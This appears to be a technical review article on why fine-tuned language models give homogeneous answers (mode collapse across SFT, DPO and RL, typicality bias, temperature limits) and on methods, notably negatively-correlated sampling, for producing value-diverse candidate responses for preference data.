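Length does not explain why the 12 models tested in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote similar research hypotheses, even though longer answers have more room for the same standard points. Models that wrote longer hypotheses did repeat themselves more, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.68 on two sets of papers, but length correlated only weakly with a model's similarity to the other models (0.32 and 0.27).

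### Where in training the variety disappears

One comparison in the *Census* suggests that the final stages of training strongly affect how alike models' answers are. DeepSeek's v3-0324 model gave the same answer eight times in 35 of the 96 categories. The later v3.2 did so in only 7 and gave some of the most unusual answers of all the models. The *Census* attributes this gap to training done after the base model, the version that has learned only to continue text.

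To find which stages of training reduce variety, researchers compare checkpoints, copies of one model saved after each stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) did this for Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average distance in meaning between them. The table gives the change at each stage as a share of the base model's variety.

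| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons in writing before it answers) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (skips the first two stages) | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The training data seem to matter as well as the method. Think was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, so it learned to imitate a narrow source. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model, then trained on answers from more sources, which restored some of the variety. Preference training then reduced Instruct's variety by another 23 points, but it reduced Think's only slightly because little variety remained after fine-tuning.

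Think lost 78% of the base model's variety on prompts from the PRISM dataset, which were among the worst affected. However, a model judge preferred the tuned models' answers to the base model's more than 80% of the time, so some of the lost variety may have been poor text. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues could separate the loss of bad answers from the loss of good ones. In one test of instruction following, 83% of the narrowing remained when they counted only correct answers, while in one programming test less than 10% did. Condolences can't be marked correct or incorrect, so this method can't show how much of the narrowing there is a loss of good answers.

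Other studies find that variety is lost at different stages of training. Karouzos and colleagues cite Robert Kirk and colleagues (2024), who found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses a reward learned from raters' choices, reduces variety among answers to one prompt and across prompts. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and direct preference optimization reduced it. After alignment, for between 40% and 79% of the questions in a test of common misconceptions, all the answers to a question had the same meaning.

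Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the narrowing begins before any of these stages. They tested two families of open models on Jiang and colleagues' 100 prompts and found that the answers were already very similar after SFT, before any preference training. Later stages made them only a little more similar. This comparison did not include the base models, so it could not show whether fine-tuning created the similarity or only revealed it.

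They then fine-tuned a base model themselves, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of this data dealt with the topics they planned to test, yet the resulting model favoured one comparison for most of those topics. In another run, they included the metaphor "Time is a sandwich", and the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. It adopted the sandwich metaphor only when they repeated the example five to seven times. By contrast, one example of a comparison the model already favoured was enough to raise that comparison's share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic.

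Base models also gave similar answers, without any fine-tuning, when the prompt made them behave like an assistant. When Llama's base model was asked only to complete a sentence about time, its comparisons ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same sentence, 87% of the answers mentioned a river.

The experiments cover only five topics and one small fine-tuning dataset, so they can't establish what happens with condolences. They show that a developer cannot assume a base model will give varied responses. It may do so when continuing an arbitrary piece of text, but repeat itself when the prompt sets up the kind of exchange raters will see. Recent base models may also have learned this repetitiveness from chatbot conversations in their training data. Fortier and colleagues suggest this as a reason one of their models, Qwen3, needed less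 prompting to converge.

### How reward training sharpens a distribution

Preference training can turn a modest lead for one kind of answer into near-total dominance. For each prompt, the standard method looks for a model π that maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(y) is the reward for answer *y* and π_ref is the reference model from which training starts. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution by setting the derivative with respect to each answer's probability to zero, with a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to one:

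r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The best model therefore multiplies each old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. A small β makes that factor more extreme.

Suppose a starting model writes secular and spiritual condolences equally often, and 60% of raters prefer the secular one. The Bradley-Terry model represents this preference as a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 1, the tuned model would write secular condolences 60% of the time, which happens to match the vote. With β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and secular condolences make up 98% of the answers. Four independent answers would then include a spiritual one about 7% of the time. If the developer used that model to collect the next round of preferences, the 40% of raters who prefer spiritual condolences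 would rarely see one.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to concentrate to the first term, the average reward. The KL term only limits this pressure. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the exact optimum gives some probability to every answer the reference model could write. In theory, then, training makes spiritual condolences rarer but never removes them.

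In practice, training may narrow the answers further than the formula implies. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a model cannot represent the exact optimum and β is small, training tends to settle on a highly concentrated set of answers. The formula leaves the ratio between two equally rewarded answers unchanged, but training on a limited number of samples can shift it. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) describes the resulting feedback loop for tasks with checkable answers, in which a solution with a small early lead is sampled more often, so it is reinforced more and becomes even more likely to be sampled.

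### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a different group from the one behind Community Alignment, trace part of the narrowing to the raters. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters carry this tendency into their choices, they will favour typical text even when a less typical answer is just as good. The researchers call this typicality bias and model the reward as

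r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y) + noise

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, and log π_ref(y) stands for how typical it is, since a base model gives higher probability to the kind of text it has often seen. A positive α means that raters reward typicality for its own sake. Substituting this reward into the optimum above, without the noise, gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

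When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so training raises the base model's probabilities to a power above one. This makes common answers even more common, although nobody thinks they are better.

Suppose a base model writes secular condolences 80% of the time and spiritual ones 20% of the time, and people consider both equally good.

| Power γ | Secular | Spiritual | Chance of at least one spiritual reply in four draws |
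|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 80% | 20% | 59% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 5.9% | 22% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 1.5% | 6% |

A power of three means that α is twice β. The calculation treats each kind of condolence as a single answer, but each kind includes many texts, and the power applies to the probability of each text. The table's numbers still hold if both kinds contain the same number of texts and the texts within each kind are equally likely. If the spiritual replies were rarer only because there were a quarter as many ways to write one, every text would start with the same probability and the 80–20 split would not change.

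To test for typicality bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a preference dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and the same correctness rating, the more typical answer tended to receive the higher helpfulness rating. The researchers estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, each with a margin of 0.07. Chance is very unlikely to explain these results.

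But correctness is only part of what makes an answer good. Clear, well-organised text is probably both more typical and more helpful, so some of the measured bias may be a reasonable preference for clarity. The estimate also can't be turned directly into a power for the table above, because the test measured typicality per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

The evidence on training stages also limits how much typicality bias can explain. SFT doesn't use raters' choices, yet Karouzos and colleagues found the largest losses there for both Think and Instruct, and Fortier and colleagues found strong similarity before preference training began. Fortier and colleagues also found that the comparison a base model favours isn't always the one its tuned version favours. If preference training only sharpened the base model's habits, the favourites should stay the same,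 although the result also depends on how the researchers prompted the base model. *Verbalized Sampling* describes the bias both as a fundamental cause of mode collapse and as something that worsens other causes, and the evidence fits the second, more modest claim better.

### Why temperature changes wording more than values

Raising the temperature to bring back rarer answers affects every token, including those where only one choice makes sense. Sampling at temperature *T* raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T*, so *T* = 3 would seem to reverse a training process that had cubed the probabilities.

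Suppose a single token decides whether a condolence will be spiritual, and the token that makes it spiritual has a probability of 1.5%. Elsewhere in the reply, the only sensible next word has a probability of 99%, and 1,000 wrong words share the remaining 1% equally.

| Temperature | Chance of the spiritual reply | Chance of the sensible word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 99% |
| 1.5 | 5.9% | 68% |
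| 2 | 11% | 24% |
| 3 | 20% | 4% |

Raising the temperature makes the text incoherent long before it restores the original mix of condolences. A top-p setting of 0.9 would remove most of the wrong words at moderate temperatures, but at *T* = 1 or 1.5 it would also remove the spiritual reply, because the secular token alone has more than 90% of the probability.

Wording varies much more easily than outlook. A hundred-word reply has dozens of places where two phrasings are almost equally likely, such as "call a friend" and "phone a friend", so two sampled replies will differ in wording even at an ordinary temperature. The outlook of a reply depends on fewer choices, and in those one option is usually much more likely than the others. Later words can also turn an unusual start back into a common answer, as when "Have faith" is followed by "in yourself".

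The Olmo 3 results fit this explanation. On prompts that asked for stories, the final Think model's responses varied more in wording than the base model's (a score of 0.80, up from 0.23) but less in meaning (0.20, down from 0.54). However, *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that newer tuned models used a narrower range of grammar and vocabulary in news writing than older ones.

The gap between the most likely answer and the rest can also be much larger than in the example. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts that called for an even choice among several options, and models gave the same option more than 94% of the time. The options' scores sometimes differed by more than 14. With a gap of 14, the less likely option appears about once in 1.2 million draws at *T* = 1, and still only about once in 1,100 at *T* =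 2.

Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which screens out unlikely tokens more strictly when the model is confident. Very close repetition became less common, but 61% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p may not increase variety, so the result is little evidence about other ways to get different answers from a trained model.

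### One model's habits and habits that models share

Mode collapse and algorithmic monoculture affect preference data differently. Mode collapse means that a single model keeps giving the same answer. If models from different companies each repeated a different answer, a developer could restore variety by putting one response from each into the candidate set. Monoculture means that different models have the same most common answers, so mixing their responses adds little variety.

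Fortier and colleagues' base models show both patterns. When the prompt imitated an assistant, Llama 3.1 mostly compared time to a river, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 mostly compared it to a thief, so mixing the models would produce at least two metaphors. But all three favoured a shadow for doubt and a bridge for language, so mixing them would mostly repeat those metaphors. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) found similar overlap on a test that asks for unrelated words. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent answers in all three model families it tested.

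Shared training material is a likely reason that aligned models give similar answers. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to large collections of web text that many developers use, along with similar model designs and alignment methods. Developers also train models on other models' answers, which can pass habits from one company's model to another's. The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, for example, included text from DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and several GPT models. Typicality bias, raters' preference for typical text, could strengthen the effect. If base models trained on much the same web text agree on what is typical, and raters everywhere share this bias, each company's training will push its model towards the same answers even if the companies never share data.

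A model that gives similar answers by default may still be able to write different ones. The models in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* could describe the right mix of options even though they almost always picked the same one. When *Verbalized Sampling* prompted a tuned model for several answers with their probabilities, the answers regained about two-thirds of the base model's variety.

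Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use cannot restore the lost variety on their own. They tested this by stopping the Think models from reasoning in writing before they answered, which did not bring the variety back, but they did not ask the models for different answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues varied the prompt, the measured variety rose.

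## Ways of producing candidate responses that differ

A trained model can often write replies that it rarely gives by default, so a developer who wants varied candidates can request variety directly. Zhang and colleagues do this with negatively-correlated (NC) sampling, which greatly raises value coverage, the share of candidate sets that contain at least one response expressing a given value. But the added responses are useful only if people who hold those values would want them, and the evidence for that is weaker.

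### Four responses in one pass

In the version of NC sampling that Zhang and colleagues tested, a single model receives the user's message and an instruction that begins "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The rest of the instruction only covers how to mark where each response starts. The model writes all four responses in one pass, predicting each token from all the text before it, so each response after the first depends on the earlier ones.

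Let *x* be the user's message and *c* the instruction. Four independent draws have the joint probability

p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x) · p(y₃ | x) · p(y₄ | x)

while the probability of a set written in one pass is

p(y₁ | x, c) · p(y₂ | x, c, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, c, y₁, y₂) · p(y₄ | x, c, y₁, y₂, y₃)

When a model draws condolences independently, a secular first one has no effect on the second. When the model writes them in one pass, a secular first condolence can make another secular one less likely, which is the negative correlation in the method's name. The formula does not guarantee this, because a model that has just written a secular reply might write another. The method works only if the model follows the instruction to vary its replies.

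Zhang and colleagues published candidate sets from six models for the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" GPT-4o's four independent replies all begin "Of course!" and ask what is on the user's mind. In its NC set, the first reply treats procrastination as a possible sign that the user needs a break or some company. The second offers to talk through the task. The third suggests working on it for five minutes and warns that chatting may be another way to delay. The fourth says a conversation can be worth having for its own sake.

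These replies differ in outlook as well as wording, so a rater's choice among them could show how the rater feels about rest and work. The method produced less variety with Qwen2.5-72B, whose four NC replies all still describe a break as welcome.

To collect Community Alignment, the researchers used a longer instruction that ruled out openings such as "As a X" and required each response to make sense on its own. The first rule was meant to prevent replies like one of Llama-3.3-70B's NC replies to the procrastination message, which starts "As someone who values productivity". Raters saw three NC responses and one default response in the first turn of each conversation, and four NC responses in each later turn.

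### How much coverage rises

The researchers measured coverage on everyday prompts with GPT-4o as the judge. It compared each response with a balanced response to the same prompt and picked the one closer to a given value. The first two columns of figures below are the researchers' averages across models, and the last two are calculated from those averages.

| Value | Four independent draws | NC sampling | Most that spreading out the same responses could achieve | Independent draws needed to match NC sampling |
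|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% | 22% | at least 23 |
| Survival | 30% | 53% | 44% | at least 9 |

Zhang and colleagues say in their text that 60–80% of temperature-sampled sets lack even one traditional or survival response. This does not quite match the averages in a figure caption, which imply that 85% of sets lack a traditional response and 70% lack a survival response. The text and caption might be consistent if the text refers to sets that lack both, which the averages put at between 55% and 70%, but Zhang and colleagues do not specify this.

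To match NC sampling by drawing more responses, a developer would need many of them. If four independent draws miss traditional values 85% of the time, *n* draws miss them at least 0.85^(n/4) of the time. Bringing this down to 40% requires

n = 4 × ln(0.40) / ln(0.85) ≈ 22.6

or 23 responses. The true number is probably higher because prompts differ. A request for a wedding toast might produce a traditional reply fairly often and a question about productivity almost never, so extra draws would mostly add to sets that already had one. The developer would also have to pick four of the 23 to show to raters, which requires a way to recognise the traditional ones.

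Negative correlation cannot account for most of the gain in traditional coverage, despite the method's name. Suppose a share *q* of a model's responses to a prompt are traditional. The probability that four independent draws include at least one traditional response is 1 − (1 − *q*)⁴. If the model wrote traditional responses just as often but never put two in one set while another set had none, coverage would rise to 4*q*, or to 100% if *q* is a quarter or more. This is at most 1.46 times the coverage from independent draws, for any *q*. Spreading out the same responses could therefore raise traditional coverage from 15% to no more than 22%.

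The rest of the gain must come from the instruction making the model write traditional responses more often. To reach 60% coverage, at least 15% of all NC responses must be traditional, even if no set contains more than one. A developer might therefore get much of the benefit by requesting replies separately and asking each time for one that reflects a less common outlook.

The coverage figures also don't measure how strongly a response expresses a value. A response slightly more traditional than the balanced one counts as much as a prayer, although under the choice model a faint difference reveals far less about a rater. The judge also got about a fifth of the comparisons between hand-labelled English responses wrong on the traditional dimension. Since a set needs only one traditional label to count as covered, occasional errors in that direction would inflate the results for both methods.

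### Other ways to ask one model for variety

Troshin, Saparina and colleagues (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, tested one-pass generation without mentioning values. They gave grade-school maths problems to five Qwen3 models and compared independent draws with two alternatives. In one, the model listed several solutions in a single pass. In the other, the researchers called the model again for each new solution and showed it the earlier ones.

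Both alternatives produced more varied wording and arithmetic in all five models. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the score for distinct word sequences rose from 38 with independent draws to 70 with either alternative. Smaller sets tend to score higher because they have less room for repetition, and the one-pass method produced only 3.6 usable solutions per problem, compared with 4.9 for independent draws. But repeated calls produced about as many solutions as independent draws, so set size cannot explain the whole gain.

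*Verbalized Sampling* also requests several responses at once but has the model state a probability for each. It argues that a trained model gives the most typical answer to whatever kind of request it receives, so a request for one joke yields the most typical joke, and a request for five yields a typical list. A request for jokes with their probabilities yields something closer to the full range of jokes in the text the model learned from.

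In their human study, 30 people for each task rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One response per request | A list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Requesting a list produced nearly all of the gain for jokes, while adding probabilities produced most of it for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little benefit from the probabilities in a test on simple questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 50 answers, its coverage was 89.8% with a plain request for all the answers, 84.3% with one version of Verbalized Sampling and 68.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt.

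Matching the range of the training text is also a different goal from producing candidates that express different values. If few of the condolences in that text were spiritual, samples that matched it would rarely include a spiritual one. A variant of the method requests only responses with a stated probability below a threshold such as 10%, and lowering the threshold increased variety. But an unlikely response may just have unusual wording, so this variant does not ensure that the values differ.

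Persona prompts, which tell the model to reply as a particular kind of person, give the developer more control. A developer could request one condolence from a devout grandmother and another from a secular counsellor. But someone has to write the personas, and the results depend on how well the model imitates them. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work that prompted a model for opinions for and against a given statement. Their own instruction applies to more kinds of messages, including requests to chat, which contain no statement to agree or disagree with.

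Developers could also change the language of the prompt. The researchers found that some models' replies became more traditional and survival-oriented in Hindi. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, its English reply emphasised civic engagement and inclusivity, while its Hindi reply emphasised free access and saving time. A developer could translate a prompt into Hindi, collect the model's reply and translate that reply back.

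Zhang and colleagues suggest this kind of back-translation but leave it to future work. It may be of limited use, because replies in French, Italian and Portuguese mostly expressed values similar to those in the English ones. A rater might also choose between the two Wikipedia introductions for reasons unrelated to values, because the English one is mostly a long paragraph and the Hindi one contains a numbered list.

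### Selecting from a pool or changing the model

Mixing responses from many models needs no special instruction, but it helps only if the models have different outlooks. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 recent models, and nearly all of them leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values in English. PRISM's candidate responses came from 21 older models, yet Zhang and colleagues found them less useful for training than negatively correlated (NC) responses from one model.

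A developer can also generate a large pool of responses and select a varied set from it. Zhang and colleagues mention determinantal point processes, an established mathematical method for doing this, as a precedent for NC sampling. Such a process picks a set with probability proportional to the determinant of a table of similarities between its members. For two equally good responses with similarity *s*, the determinant is

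1 − s²

so near-duplicates rarely appear together.

Suppose a pool of 100 condolences contains one spiritual reply and 99 secular ones. Any two secular replies have a similarity of 0.9, and the spiritual reply has a similarity of 0.6 with each secular one. A pair picked at random includes the spiritual reply 2% of the time. The determinantal process raises this to only 6.4%, because there are so many secular pairs. Always choosing the pair with the largest determinant would include the spiritual reply every time.

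This approach depends on a similarity measure that detects differences in values, and a measure of overall meaning may miss them. Selection also cannot add a value missing from the pool. Zhang and colleagues did not test the approach on preference data.

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains the model itself to give more varied responses. For each training prompt, the model generates a pool of responses, and a reward function scores them. The method then pairs the most unusual of the high-scoring responses, as the preferred one, with the most common of the low-scoring responses, as the rejected one. The model trains on these pairs with the usual direct preference optimization (DPO) loss. "Unusual" can mean that the model gives the response a low probability, that it contains rare words, or that another language model rates it as different from the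 rest.

When asked to invent random characters, the original Llama model named more than 10% of them Astrid. After training with the new method, names, birthplaces and occupations were up to 45.6% more varied than after ordinary DPO, with no loss of quality. On a story-writing task, the method increased diversity by 74.6%.

A developer could use a model trained this way to write candidate responses, but the method favors only responses that score highly. If the scores came from a reward model trained on the ratings of people who mostly liked secular condolences, a spiritual condolence might score too low, however unusual it was. Lanchantin and colleagues tested the method on invented characters and story keywords, where differences in values matter much less.

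### Responses that participants write

People can also write the candidate responses. Zhang and colleagues ran their pilot on Remesh, an online platform where participants write free-form answers and vote on one another's. Participants who disliked all the prepared responses could describe a better one. A similar process could produce sets of candidate responses.

If one in five participants wrote in a traditional style, four responses chosen at random would include at least one traditional response about 59% of the time. That nearly matches the coverage of NC sampling without relying on a model to determine what counts as diverse. Participants could also raise concerns that the researchers hadn't anticipated and the model hadn't generated.

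The drawback is that people and models write differently. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), the median human answer to an open survey question about drone data was 12 words long, compared with 31 for language models. If a candidate set mixed the two, raters might choose the longer and more polished text regardless of the values it expresses. A model could expand the participants' drafts to a similar length, but it might also reintroduce its own habits. Writing a good reply also takes much longer than choosing one, and people willing to write may differ from those who only want to choose.

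### The model's idea of diversity as the new limit

With NC sampling, the disagreements that the data can record depend on what the model produces as "diverse values." In the procrastination sets, the main contrast is between taking a break and getting back to work. None of the 24 NC replies from the six models mentions religion or duty to one's family. A rater who believes idleness is a moral failing would find replies that encourage work, but none that gives this reason.

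Zhang and colleagues find these examples somewhat reassuring because they include values that do not fit neatly into the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. Their view is reasonable, since the instruction does not mention those dimensions and coverage of all four poles still improved. Yet 40% of NC sets contained no traditional response, and 47% contained no survival response. The researchers also acknowledge that success on two broad dimensions does not show that NC sampling captures other differences.

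A developer can name the dimensions in the instruction to make sure both poles appear. Zhang and colleagues did this to prepare responses for a separate survey of people's preferences, then chose and labelled the best examples by hand. However, naming the dimensions limits in advance which disagreements can appear. If every set contrasts a traditional reply with a secular one, raters will look divided over tradition even if they care more about whether a chatbot gives advice or just listens. Responses written by participants can help check for values that the named dimensions miss. In the pilot, the researchers looked for such values when they sorted what people had written.

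### Caricatures and differences in quality

A response can express traditional values in a way that few traditional people would like. Suppose the only spiritual condolence in each set tells the grieving user that death is God's will and that they should stop questioning it. Many religious raters would choose a secular reply. The data would then suggest that these raters prefer secular condolences, when in fact they dislike being lectured.

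Having raters choose between responses partly protects against caricatures, since an unpopular caricature will lose and the model will not learn to write it. But the choices alone don't show why it lost. If every spiritual reply in the dataset is also preachy, an analyst cannot tell which feature raters disliked without their written explanations.

Requests for variety can also lower quality. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that asking for a list of responses, with or without probabilities, somewhat reduced the quality of creative writing, though less so in larger models. Troshin and colleagues found that accuracy in maths usually changed little, but repeated calls reduced the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 94% to 73%, and one-pass generation reduced a small reasoning model's from 89% to 73%. They attribute part of the loss to failures in extracting the answers. If a model expresses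 unfamiliar outlooks less well, raters may reject those responses for their quality rather than their outlook.

The order of the responses can also matter. In all six published NC sets for the procrastination message, the first reply readily agrees to chat, and in five of them the second steers the user back towards the task. If the models wrote the replies in this order, a rater who tends to pick the first one would appear to value rest over work.

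Shuffling the responses before raters see them would solve this problem. Differences in length and tone are harder to remove. A developer could generate short, long, warm and matter-of-fact versions of each outlook and vary which ones appear together. Across many choices, an analyst could then estimate the effect of the outlook separately from the effects of length and tone. NC sampling does not do this by itself, because the instruction specifies only the values.

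### Comparisons with what people write

Several studies from 2026 compare the range of models' and humans' answers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, model-written answers about drone data mentioned a median of four themes, while human answers mentioned one. Yet the model-written answers were more alike, with an average similarity in meaning of 0.54, compared with 0.35 for the human ones. This may be partly because they were longer, and longer answers have room for more of the same themes. Mentioning many views in each response therefore doesn't guarantee that the responses will differ from one another.

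*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) tested whether persona prompts help. The researchers grouped human book reviews into perspectives, which are typical combinations of the aspects a review discusses, and checked how many appeared in reviews by five models. The figures below are average coverage scores for three of the models. Human reviews scored 97.6.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Temperature 1.5 | Personas |
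|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 35.9 | 40.8 | 50.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 28.5 | 29.1 | 33.8 |
| OLMo2 1B | 43.4 | 51.6 | 39.5 |

Personas increased coverage for four of the five models but reduced it for OLMo2 1B, the smallest. Even GPT-4.1 covered only about half as many perspectives as people did. The models mentioned many of the same aspects of a book as human reviewers but combined them in fewer ways, and the study calls this diversity "merely performative". That fits the worry about caricatures, although reviewing a book is a different task from advising a grieving user.

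More detailed personas may not make AI responses as varied as human opinions. *More Is Not More* (2026) compared 19 ways of producing varied opinions, using seven chat models and 100 open-ended questions from real users. Adding detail to the personas brought diminishing returns, and shortcuts had limited effect.

Models can match or exceed human variety on a narrow measure. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), people gave the most evenly spread answers in sentence completion, but one high-temperature setup with Gemini 2.5 gave more evenly spread answers than people did in word association. The model may still have produced different associations from people, or the same ones in different proportions.

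Newer benchmarks compare content more directly. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, which extracts individual opinions from real online discussions, groups similar ones and uses model judges to check which groups appear in a model's responses. Researchers could test NC sampling for preference data in a similar way, by asking people to write the replies they want to a set of prompts and counting how many of the resulting kinds of reply appear in NC candidate sets. Zhang and colleagues collected such replies in their pilot, but their coverage figures measure only whether responses fall on one side or the other of a balanced reply.

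## Training models on similar and on varied candidates

Greater value coverage is useful only if training methods can use it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training two Llama models on three datasets that used the same prompts but got their candidate responses from different sources. The models learned much more about a rater's preferences from varied candidates than from ordinary ones, though they learned something from both.

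### PRISM and the three datasets

The prompts came from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), for which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots in late 2023. Participants could open a conversation about anything, about something that reflected their values, or about something that people around them would disagree on. They rated up to four responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The researchers told the models to stay within 50 words so that length would not affect the ratings.

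Kirk and colleagues found that the preferred model's two responses in later turns were more alike in style and content than first-turn responses from different models, and that participants gave them closer ratings. This fits the choice model, although the ratings could also be close because both responses came from a model the participant already liked.

Zhang and colleagues chose PRISM because many of its conversations concern values and its raters are unusually diverse. If training failed to pick up differences in values, then, irrelevant topics would probably not be the cause. They used only the opening prompts, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, and replaced the human ratings with a model judge's labels.

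For the first dataset, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 wrote four responses to each prompt independently at temperature 1. The second dataset kept PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models available in 2023. For the third, the same Llama model wrote four responses in one pass under the NC instruction. The first and third datasets differ only in the sampling method, while the second also differs in which models wrote the responses and how long they could be.

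### A judge that can declare a tie

The judge, GPT-4o, simulated a rater who cares about a single value. It read a prompt, two responses and a definition of one value dimension, then decided which response was closer to a given pole of that dimension. It could declare a tie if the responses expressed the value equally or the dimension was irrelevant. The researchers had GPT-4o judge each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as a tie.

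They added the tie option because two ordinary responses to the same prompt often express similar values. On 120 pairs they had labelled by hand, the judge scored 85.8% on the traditional/secular-rational dimension and 78.3% on the survival/self-expression dimension. It received half a point when it wrongly declared a tie or missed one.

Four responses make six pairs. Each response earned one point for every pair it won and half a point for every tie, and the one with the highest total became the chosen response. If several shared the top score, the researchers picked one arbitrarily.

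Suppose the judge is labelling four condolences for a rater who wants traditional values. If all four are equally secular, each scores 1.5 and the choice is arbitrary. If one is a prayer, it scores 3 and the others score 1 each, so all three comparisons between the chosen response and the rejected ones are informative. If one is more secular than the rest, it scores 0 and the others score 2 each. The judge then chooses arbitrarily among those three, and only one of the three comparisons between the chosen response and the rejected ones is informative.

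Arbitrary choices discourage change in direct preference optimization (DPO). For each pair, let *m* be how far training has raised the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one, multiplied by a constant. The DPO loss is −log σ(m). If chance decides which response counts as chosen, the average loss is

½[−log σ(m) − log σ(−m)]

which is smallest at m = 0, where training has left the odds unchanged. A rater who wanted secular condolences would face the same ties, so the two raters' datasets differ reliably only where the judge saw a difference between the responses.

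In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the judge also scored the responses the model wrote during training, comparing each one with a random candidate response to the same prompt. A developer with a finished dataset would lack this advantage. But the model still learns nothing from a group whose responses all tie with that candidate.

### The win rates

The researchers trained Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. For prompt steering, they used ten training prompts with their chosen responses as examples. They ran DPO and GRPO after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). On the test prompts, the judge that had labelled the training data compared each adapted model's answers with the original model's. The table shows the win rates in percent, with the 8B model's first.

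| Target value | Method | One model, temperature 1 | 21 models | NC sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Prompt steering | 49.0 / 50.5 | 51.1 / 51.6 | 52.5 / 58.5 |
| | SFT | 49.5 / 50.2 | 56.3 / 54.1 | 69.6 / 70.8 |
| | DPO | 48.9 / 49.8 | 56.3 / 52.9 | 81.2 / 81.6 |
| | GRPO | 51.2 / 61.6 | 58.3 / 58.9 | 82.7 / 79.4 |
| Secular-rational | Prompt steering | 50.3 / 50.2 | 50.2 / 50.4 | 53.8 / 56.2 |
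| | SFT | 51.3 / 49.7 | 49.9 / 50.6 | 57.0 / 55.3 |
| | DPO | 52.8 / 51.0 | 52.7 / 51.9 | 70.1 / 64.0 |
| | GRPO | 51.9 / 48.6 | 49.9 / 50.0 | 64.4 / 54.6 |
| Survival | Prompt steering | 40.1 / 43.3 | 49.4 / 52.3 | 42.8 / 53.0 |
| | SFT | 46.9 / 52.2 | 61.4 / 60.0 | 73.9 / 78.4 |
| | DPO | 50.9 / 58.1 | 61.6 / 60.0 | 80.8 / 85.2 |
| | GRPO | 49.2 / 57.3 | 65.0 / 62.2 | 79.6 / 88.4 |
| Self-expression | Prompt steering | 60.9 / 57.7 | 54.5 / 56.2 | 77.0 / 86.2 |
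| | SFT | 56.8 / 51.2 | 52.3 / 53.6 | 77.1 / 70.3 |
| | DPO | 67.6 / 59.0 | 63.2 / 61.5 | 95.8 / 87.1 |
| | GRPO | 57.0 / 43.3 | 53.8 / 50.1 | 87.7 / 63.7 |

NC sampling produced the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 comparisons. The exception was prompt steering of the 8B model towards survival values, where the 21-model data did better. Zhang and colleagues say that NC sampling raised the fine-tuning methods' win rates from near chance to around 70–90%, but five of the six secular-rational results fall below that range. The original models already lean secular-rational, which leaves less room for a gain.

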